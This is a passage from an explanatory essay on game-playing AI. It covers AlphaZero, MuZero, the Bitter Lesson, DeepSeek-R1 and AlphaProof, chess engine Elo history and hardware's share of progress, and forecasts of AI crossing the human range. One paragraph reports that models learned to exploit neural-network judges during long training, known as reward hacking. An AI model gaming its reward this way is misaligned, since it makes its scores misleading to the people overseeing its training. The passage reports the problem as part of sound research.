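| X | 0.52 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The next simulation tries Y, even though X has the better average, because the search has visited Y less often. That visit lowers Y's bonus to about 0.26, so if Y's average is unchanged, the following simulation goes back to X. Z's results would have to be much better for the search to visit it often.

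During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and played both sides itself, which is what researchers mean by self-play. Every finished game supplied a result z, which was −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Every search also supplied a list of visit shares, written π. In the example above, the shares after 16 visits are about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity, which researchers call the loss:

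loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pulls the network's probabilities p towards the visit shares, so the probability of X would move from 0.6 towards 0.69 and that of Z from 0.1 towards 0.06. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's parameters θ.

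The loop improves the network because a search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from a better network.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish four hours into a nine-hour training run. In a 100-game match between them, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed it to a few promising lines. Silver and colleagues call this arguably a more "human-like" way of searching, an idea they credit to Shannon. The same algorithm, with almost no changes, also beat the best programs at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

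The DeepMind team describe AlphaZero as starting with no knowledge except the rules, and they list the exceptions. The network's layout matched the grid of the board. The program used the rules to generate positions during the search and to score finished games. The team set the amount of random exploration according to how many legal moves each game usually offers, and they stopped very long games. AlphaZero had far less built in than Deep Blue, but to make up for it, it had to play 44 million games of chess in training, generated on 5,000 specialized chips. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. By Chollet's measure of intelligence, AlphaZero gets much more credit than Deep Blue for having so little built in, but loses a lot of it for learning so inefficiently from practice.

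The team also trained a separate network for each game, though the same training method worked for all of them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls the design a general architecture for learning games but notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Chess programmers then combined the two traditions. Silver and colleagues had suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages over many of the network's errors, while minimax carries the largest error through to the final decision. Until then, alpha-beta engines with neural networks had been unable to compete. But in 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu invented a small network fast enough for alpha-beta search, and Stockfish adopted it in version 12 in 2020. Stockfish's developers trained the network to predict the score that the old hand-built formula would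 give after a moderately deep search. Maharaj and colleagues report that the network is about half as fast as the formula but evaluates positions accurately enough to more than make up for it.

They also compared Stockfish 14 with Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's design and became stronger than it, on a famous puzzle that had stumped several grandmasters in 1987. White wins by giving up pieces in a 15-move sequence. On a corrected version of the puzzle, Stockfish found the win in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela did not find it after examining 60 million positions, because it spent 92.5% of them on a different first move that its network rated higher. When the researchers gave Leela the first move, it found the rest after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. A network can greatly shorten a search when it rates moves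 well, but its errors can steer the search away from the answer. One puzzle doesn't settle which engine is better, and people have since found much stranger blind spots in superhuman Go programs.

### MuZero

AlphaZero could look ahead only because it had the exact rules and could use them to compute the result of any move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that such planning can't be directly applied to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants, where nobody has a perfect simulator. Their program, MuZero, learns its own model of the game.

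MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on hidden states, without looking up the rules.

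DeepMind trained the model on stretches of games that MuZero had played, running it forward five steps from a starting point. DeepMind adjusted all three parts together so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities matched what had happened in the game and what the search had found. The hidden states only had to contain information that helps predict those three things, so they didn't need to resemble a board and could leave out details that don't affect the result.

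MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record average score on 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark on which earlier planning methods had done badly. In Go, its learned model remained accurate enough for searches a hundred times longer than those in training. But in the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate there.

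DeepMind's MuZero searched without being given the rules, but it still had to practise on a real game program, which responded to its moves, listed the legal moves in the current position and reported the score. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames for each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed. MuZero's model also assumed that an action always has the same effect in the same state, and the method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

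### What each design needs from its task

| Design | Known rules or a simulator | Full information | Exact score | Cheap, unlimited practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Needs a complete procedure | Yes | No, because a correct procedure guarantees the answer | No |
| Alpha-beta engine such as Deep Blue | Yes, for every step of the search | Yes | Yes for finished games, plus a hand-built estimate for unfinished ones | No |
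| AlphaZero | Yes, for every step of the search | Yes | Yes, the result of the game | Yes, tens of millions of games |
| MuZero | No rules in the search, but a working game to play in | Yes, or nearly so | Yes, the result or the points | Yes, up to billions of frames |

Each newer design needs less human knowledge, but the learning programs need more practice. Chess happens to meet every need in the table. It has the simple rules and open board that Lee pointed to, nobody disputes the result of a game, and a computer can play a game against itself in seconds for almost no money.

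Washing dishes is easy for most people but meets almost none of these needs. Nobody can write down exactly how a greasy plate will slide in a wet hand. A robot's cameras can't see the back of the plate or what is under the foam. "Clean enough" isn't an exact score, and a robot that has to practise millions of times will break a lot of plates. A method that beats every human at chess can therefore be useless for washing dishes, and the reason has little to do with which task people find harder.

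This partly explains Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. Moravec himself attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are bad at it and it seems harder than it is.

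The evolutionary explanation accounts well for why people misjudge difficulty, but it is less useful for predicting which old skills machines will learn first. Recognizing speech and recognizing objects both depend on ancient abilities, yet both became much easier for machines once researchers had huge collections of recordings and labelled pictures. These collections let machines practice easily and gave them a definite right answer, while robots learning to use their hands had neither. Whether a task offers these two things seems to predict progress better than how long ago humans evolved the skill.

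But the needs in the table are those of particular designs, and researchers can sometimes remove them. Poker hides the opponent's cards, but other programs have beaten top professionals using methods made for hidden information. MuZero did not need the written rules. Engineers can also train a robot in an approximate simulator, though the skill may not transfer to a real kitchen. A task that doesn't meet the needs in the table may therefore still be solvable with a different method.

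### The Bitter Lesson

The best argument that game programs predicted wider progress in AI came from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, as the price of computation fell exponentially, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers who built in what they knew made quick progress and then stalled, while others eventually overtook them by scaling up search and learning.

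Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and when Deep Blue won, they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and wasn't how people play. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Sutton also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not the discoveries themselves.

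If Sutton is right, the researchers who dismissed Deep Blue missed its importance as evidence that methods which can use more computation would succeed in other fields too. Deep Blue's skill didn't extend beyond chess, so this inference, like Shannon's hope for chess, is about methods.

Deep Blue is an awkward example of the lesson, though. Its designers worked hard to put the contents of chess books on a chip, so it won through both search and human knowledge. AlphaZero fits the lesson much better, since it replaced that knowledge with learning and won. But the benefit of more computation depends on where it is used. AlphaZero examined almost 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish, and most of its computation went into training.

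Sutton also chose cases in which computation won. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a short introduction to a reprint of the essay, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks for which problems this is true. The table above may give part of the answer. Search is limited where there is no accurate model of what each action does, and learning by trial and error is limited where there is no reliable score or no practical way to make many attempts. Speech and vision avoided this second limit because people had already produced masses of examples.

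### From games to reasoning in language models

Language models are a good test, because most of their progress came after Sutton's essay and their problems are far removed from board games. Developers first train such a model to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it then used methods that look a lot like those of the game programs to train one to solve problems.

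*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple program compared each final mathematical answer with the correct one, or ran the code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. Nobody graded the reasoning or supplied worked examples.

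The training method compares the attempts at one problem with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Leaving format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, but limits how much the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem.

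On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when going back over its reasoning.

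As with AlphaZero, DeepSeek's model learned from the results of its own attempts instead of copying people, a fixed rule scored those attempts, and large-scale practice brought large gains. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for leaving out human examples, which was that imitating human reasoning might stop the model from finding better ways to reason. The method also has a more direct link to game-playing AI, because its training algorithm is a simplified version of PPO, which OpenAI had used to train its Dota 2 system.

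There are also two big differences. The first is that AlphaZero started from random settings, while R1-Zero started from a model that had already absorbed an immense amount of human writing. Sutton wanted machines that discover things instead of containing what people have discovered, and a language model contains a great deal of that human knowledge, although it comes from data and not from the hand-written rules he attacked. The second is that R1-Zero had no opponent, so someone has to keep finding harder mathematics problems for this kind of training. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, which keeps the practice at about the right difficulty without anyone's help.

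The biggest omission was tree search, which DeepSeek had tried and abandoned early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, summarizes the company's reasons. The space of possible texts is exponentially larger than that of chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but this could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, which was hard to train well, so DeepSeek could not reproduce the repeated cycle of improvement that AlphaZero relies on.

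The problem of size is much worse for language than for chess. With roughly 30 possible moves at each turn, chess has about 810,000 sequences of four moves. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^20 sequences of four tokens, which may not even finish a sentence. Most of these are nonsense, and a good model gives them almost no probability, but an enormous number of sensible continuations remain. Half a proof is also harder to judge than half a chess game, because there is no easy way to play the proof out to a result. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a model repeatedly completed partial solutions to estimate their value. The search for a single mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

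Tree search may still work for language despite DeepSeek's failure. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it in training by making each choice larger. The search branches once every 256 tokens instead of at every token, so an answer of 16,384 tokens involves at most 64 steps. Shorter intervals required more compute, and longer ones made the search less likely to find correct solutions.

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) applies AlphaZero's training loop to written explanations of chess positions. The system joins a small language model to Leela's chess network. The model explains a position, examines the positions that follow its best candidate moves, and uses what it finds to write a better explanation. It is then trained to write that better explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that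 of a typical grandmaster on the same online scale. The general-purpose models GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2071 and 2201. The loop works for language when the subject is chess, but the researchers could use the chess engine Stockfish to spot bad moves, and few subjects have a comparable tool for finding errors.

Sutton's prediction has held up well overall, though not in every detail. Learning scaled as he expected. Explicit tree search did not carry over easily, although R1-Zero's long answers serve some of the same purpose by checking and backtracking within a single stream of text. The prediction could have failed, even though "search and learning" may seem broad enough to fit almost any success on a large computer. It would have been wrong if hand-written rules of reasoning had beaten trained models at mathematics, which did not happen.

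The need for an exact score carried over in full from chess. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training, which researchers call reward hacking. A chess program can't fake a checkmate in this way. R1-Zero was limited at writing and general questions, and it mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished R1 model more useful, DeepSeek added human-style examples and learned judges of helpfulness and safety. It used the learned judges for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them risked more reward hacking.

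### Turning mathematics into a game

Google DeepMind took a different route with AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. It recast theorem proving in a form that a game program could handle. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a computer language in which every step must follow strict rules, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks the result. A proof step is then like a legal move, and a complete proof is like a win. AlphaProof and the game programs also share some developers. Thomas Hubert and Julian Schrittwieser worked on AlphaZero and MuZero, and *NanoProof* (2026) names both in its citation of the 2025 *Nature* paper on AlphaProof.

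Practice material was scarce because translating problems into Lean by hand is very slow. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language, and AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems in total. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof can also train on many variants of it before trying again. This gives it something like the endless supply of suitable practice that self-play provides in chess.

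AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes other systems that quickly followed. Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, combines Monte Carlo tree search with reasoning in ordinary language and performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced checked proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

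Aristotle's success suggests that tree search failed at DeepSeek because it was applied to free-form text, not because the problems were mathematical. Lean immediately rejects an illegal step and shows exactly what is left to prove, while free-form text provides much less information to guide a search.

The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. If the translation got the original problem slightly wrong, the system can produce a valid proof of a different problem. Chess never had this difficulty because its rules define the game completely. People still have to decide which statements are worth proving and whether the formal versions match what they meant. Some larger projects also took a lot of their time. Two human experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalize an advanced theorem, and in another project a mathematician guided the system for ten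 days to formalize one result in mathematical physics.

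## What the chess rating curve predicts

Researchers adapted some of the methods of chess programs to other problems, but a forecaster might be interested in the programs' ratings instead. These rose fairly steadily for more than 60 years, from beginner level to far beyond the best humans. If machine ability in general rose the same way, a forecaster could extend the line to estimate when it would reach human level.

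### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo designed the rating system that bears his name, and the US chess federation adopted it in 1960. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

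Suppose A has a rating of 2,200 and B has 2,000. The exponent is −200 ÷ 400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, so E = 1 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 0.76. A should score about 76 points in 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the step is 20 and B wins, B gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 rating points. If A wins, A gains only about 5.

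The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. Ratings can therefore be compared only within a pool of players who have played each other or have opponents in common. Prost puts an average club player at around 1,500, a player of national level above 2,000 and a grandmaster above 2,500. The highest human rating so far is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

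### Six decades of engine ratings

Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, the first that could play a complete game, had a rating of around 800, about that of a human beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes this figure from a book by Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and acknowledges that the evidence for those years is weak. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above any rating a human has ever held. Machines therefore gained an average of 43 points a year over 49 years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka reached that rating, but winning one short match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating.

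Other records give similar rates. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found an average gain of 37.6 points a year for programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against humans up to 2006 and games between computers after that. On the Swedish list, the top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,573 in 2020, or 54 points a year. The association closed the list at the end of 2023, when the leading program was rated 3,586.

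*PAWN* (2026), a study of how much chess pieces are worth, gives an estimated rating of 2,747 for the original version of the engine Stockfish and 3,692 for Stockfish 18. Under the Elo formula, this 945-point gap means that the original would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18.

Comparing ratings from different lists is risky. Stockfish 14 had a rating of 3,745 on a 2021 list for fast games, higher than the figure for Stockfish 18, a much later version. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the timing of progress also differs between lists. Nearly all the progress on the Swedish list from 2007 to 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008, when the association introduced both a new version of Rybka and faster computers. On another list, the top programs all lost about 200 points at the same time in 2012. Software doesn't get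 worse with age, so the list's managers had probably changed their method.

Testing an engine against its own earlier versions also exaggerates progress. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 this way, but a rating list with many different engines showed a gain of only 379.

The human part of the scale is more dependable. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, presents several kinds of evidence that human ratings have stayed stable since the 1970s. The Swedish association also calibrated its list in 2000 with games against people. But engines stronger than the best humans can only be compared with other engines. One remedy is to test every engine against the same opponents with the same thinking time, as *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) did for engines written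 by AI coding agents. Despite these problems, all the long records show a climb of roughly 40 to 50 points a year.

### The contribution of faster computers

Ken Thompson, an engineer at Bell Laboratories (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper), did the classic experiments on hardware. He and Joe Condon built Belle, a computer designed specially for chess. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, it could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980.

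Ken Thompson made copies of Belle play each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched, counting each side's moves separately. The three-move copy scored 4 out of 20 against the four-move copy, a gap of about 240 rating points by the Elo formula. The four-move copy scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-move copy, a gap of about 170. Overall, each extra move added around 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000.

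This result suggests why ratings rose in a straight line. By one estimate that Grace cites, a computer has to be six times faster to search one move deeper. Multiplying the speed by S therefore adds log(S) ÷ log(6) moves, and the rating rises by:

gain = 200 × log(S) ÷ log(6)

Doubling the speed (S = 2) adds about 77 points. The number of positions grows exponentially with search depth, and computer speed grew exponentially with time, so Prost argues that the two cancel out and progress is steady. If speed doubles every 18 months, the gain is about 52 points a year, enough to account for the whole historical rise. Grace finds it implausible that speed explains all of it, because programmers would then have achieved almost nothing between 1978 and 1989. The best programs were also rated above 2,000 for most of that period, and Ken Thompson had found smaller gains at those ratings.

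Other evidence gives a wide range of values for a doubling of computing power:

| Evidence | Points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle's experiments, below a rating of 2,000 | 77 |
| Thompson and colleagues, from 242 points per tenfold increase | 73 |
| Grace, from later engines and programmers' rules of thumb | 30–60 |
| Stockfish developers' tests | 99 |

The last figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which uses those tests to convert rating gains into gains in software efficiency. The disagreement arises partly because doubling the number of positions searched raises a slow machine's rating much more than a fast one's. In tests of the engine Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, but going from 2 million to 4 million added only 79.

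Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. This doesn't mean that hardware produced 88% of the progress. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so fitting a line to ratings and computing power attributes to hardware some gains that came from better ideas. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in which more computing power improved the results. Those experiments show that computing power helps, but not how much of the historical rise it caused.

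Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress, although she called the data very noisy. Her best evidence for software's contribution was that a later version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger than a 2006 version on equivalent hardware.

### From 1,200 to 2,850

A middling assumption of 50 points per doubling makes it easy to estimate how long hardware alone would take to turn a weak club player into a world champion:

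(2,850 − 1,200) ÷ 50 = 33 doublings

33 × 18 months = 49.5 years

After 33 doublings a computer is about 8.6 billion times faster. Hardware contributes 50 ÷ 1.5, or 33.3 points a year, and better software shortens the climb:

| Software gain per year | Total gain per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| 16.7 points | 50 | 33 |
| 33.3 points | 66.7 | 25 |

The middle row is close to the historical rate. The assumed doubling time of 18 months is generous, because the computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, according to Thompson and colleagues. At that rate, a doubling takes almost 26 months, and hardware alone would need about 71 years. Growth was slower partly because chess moved from supercomputers to ordinary machines after Deep Blue.

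### Old programs on new machines

A more direct way to separate hardware from software is to run old programs on modern computers and modern programs at old speeds. *measuring hardware overhang*, posted in August 2020 under the name Hippke, took the second approach by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine. Hippke estimated that the engine would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz processor, three years before Deep Blue beat him on a supercomputer. Better software was worth at most 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

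The AI researcher Paul Christiano then asked for the opposite test. Hippke's *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes running Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Rebel lost all 1,000 games in an early attempt, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. In a longer run of 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which was enough to estimate a gap of 941 points.

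Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer and 2,689 on a modern machine about 200 times as fast. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on similar modern hardware, a total gain of 1,215 points over about 25 years. Faster hardware accounted for 274 of those points, or 23%, and software for the other 77%. In this test, doubling the speed raised Rebel's rating by only about 36 points on average.

Over a shorter period, hardware and software contributed more equally. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times more computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about 8 times faster in those years, enough to close half of the 379-point rating gap between the two versions.

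The split also depends on which change comes first. In Hippke's earlier test, Stockfish 8 rated roughly 3,000 on a computer about as slow as Rebel's original one, and 3,400 on modern hardware. Replacing Rebel with Stockfish 8 first would therefore add nearly 600 points, and the faster computer would then add another 400, making hardware's share about 40% instead of 23%. This comparison mixes ratings from different lists, but it shows that no single percentage can be right, because a modern program can use a fast computer better than an old program can.

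Larger computers also contributed to the software gain in another way. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that developers used them to produce some of the knowledge in modern engines, including learned rules of thumb and endgame tables. A rerun counts all of this as software, even though nobody could have produced it on 1994 computers.

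Similar patterns appear outside chess. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test of programs that solve satisfiability problems, which means determining whether any choice of true and false values meets a set of conditions. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the amount of computing used. Apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore be partly an effect of increasingly large training runs.

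### How long machines spend in the human range

Chess programs took about half a century to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of a human champion. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to cross the human range much faster. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, summarizes his argument. Einstein's brain differs far less from an average person's than a chimpanzee's does from a mouse's, even though people see a large gap between Einstein and the average person. If AI takes ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, it might get from an average person to Einstein in a day.

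Katja Grace compared this idea with the historical record in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She founded AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Grace notes that machines took about four decades to cross the human range in chess and about two in backgammon. Translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest cases of machines crossing that range quickly were in very easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She saw no obvious reason for a general method to progress faster than a narrow one, but she noted that progress in general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more data than on hardware. General AI might also gain more from each increase in computing power.

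Her rough calculation for this last possibility starts from human brains. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. Doubling brain size is then an increase of about 7 standard deviations, which would correspond to around 2 standard deviations of intelligence. Using a chess book's figure that she calls unjustified, she estimates that this would add 300 Elo points, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. At 300 points per doubling, going from 1,200 to 2,850 would take 5.5 doublings, or about eight years instead of fifty.

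This calculation is weak evidence because it extends a modest correlation among people to brains twice the normal size and assumes that size itself causes the difference. It does show that the length of the crossing depends strongly on the return to computing, which depends on the method as much as on the task.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and used Go as evidence. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. But he concluded from Grace's longer record that most crossings of the human range had been slow, and he tried to explain why.

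Alexander first considered Grace's explanation that harmful mutations make people vary a lot in ability. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, even if it is very hard to improve. This could account for a wide human range, but he didn't think it explained why that range should look wide compared with the gap between people and mice.

Perhaps people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. Alexander compared this to a child who can only run *Minecraft* on a powerful gaming computer and has to build a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. Driving is a problem for this theory. It uses vision and movement, which brains do well, yet self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers. Alternatively, a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average falls within the human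 range. Alexander thought this was partly true, but was surprised that the average would land there so often.

Finally, Alexander suggested that humans are so far beyond other animals that the range among humans is also large, in which case AI might take a long time to cross it. But evolution went from apes to humans quickly, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He admitted that this did not fit with the hard work needed for each improvement in chess engines, and he left the question open.

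A reader commenting on Grace's essay pointed out that the range from beginner to champion reflects both general ability and years of practice at chess. The champion may be only somewhat more intelligent than the beginner but far better trained. If so, the decades that machines spent in that range are weak evidence of how long a system would take to pass through the human range of general ability.

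### Time horizons and research mathematics

General-purpose models now have rating curves too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase, or about six doublings in 29 months.

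METR's fitted trend gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, which requires success 80% of the time.

The measurements have also reached a ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Chess doesn't have this problem because each stronger engine is a harder opponent for the next.

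FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organization Epoch AI, has almost no room left to measure progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% about 14 months later. The first score is from the original 50-problem test and the second is from a revised version with 43 problems, made after Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, the revision can't explain most of the rise, because the early score would have been below 50% even if every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

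For comparison, a chess player has to gain about 1,150 Elo points to go from scoring 5% against a fixed opponent to scoring 97.6%. At 50 points a year, that takes 23 years. This is only a rough guide, since mathematics problems aren't chess opponents. But AI systems clearly did not spend decades in the human range on these problems, as chess programs did in chess.

The steady return to computing power recurred, at least partly, in other fields. Thompson and colleagues found that in Go and weather forecasting, as in chess, each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain as the one before. Each increase cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing the same pattern in an index that combines many tests of language models.

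They also estimate that halving a model's error rate on a test takes about 90 times more training compute. Going from 10% wrong to 2.4% wrong takes about two halvings, or about 8,100 times more compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so extra compute for ordinary training can't account for the jump on FrontierMath. New training methods and longer reasoning probably produced much of the gain, and a curve based on past compute would not have predicted when they would arrive.

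The same models can also seem to level off on one scale and improve rapidly on another. Fogelson and colleagues imagine an engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so better models eventually make little difference to her. Another engineer wants to hand over the longest task possible, and he keeps benefiting as models improve.

### One skill and many dates

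Even a perfect forecast of chess ratings would have given the date for only one skill. Suppose a job needs three skills, and machines reach the required level in them in 1997, 2020 and 2045 respectively. A machine can't do the whole job until 2045, even if someone predicted the date for the first skill exactly.

The skills with good records are also a biased sample. Grace warns that qualities which are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, speech recognition under fixed conditions is easier to measure than the number of conditions it works in. METR's horizons cover far more than chess, but most of its tasks involve software, and they have clear criteria for success.

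Combining the curves for many skills would be better, but a forecaster would still need to know which skills matter and whether progress in one tends to bring progress in the others.

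## Whether skill at one task goes with skill at others

Transfer between tasks and correlation between scores on different tests could both be evidence linking progress in one skill to progress in others, and people often confuse the two. Correlation can exist without transfer, as seems to be the case with human chess players.

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two quantities don't tend to rise or fall together. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and several mental abilities, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Stronger players are somewhat better reasoners on average. Chess may have improved their reasoning, or good reasoners may learn chess faster and play it for longer. Finding out which requires teaching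 chess to people who wouldn't otherwise have played.

### Chess lessons and schoolwork

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of school chess lessons in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). Pupils who took the lessons finished about 0.34 standard deviations ahead of pupils who didn't, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The advantage was larger in mathematics (0.38) than in reading (0.25).

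However, most of these studies had only a passive control group, which carried on with normal lessons. A chess course also brings a new teacher, extra attention and an expectation of improvement, any of which might raise test scores for a while. An active control group takes up another new activity, so it gets the same extras without the chess.

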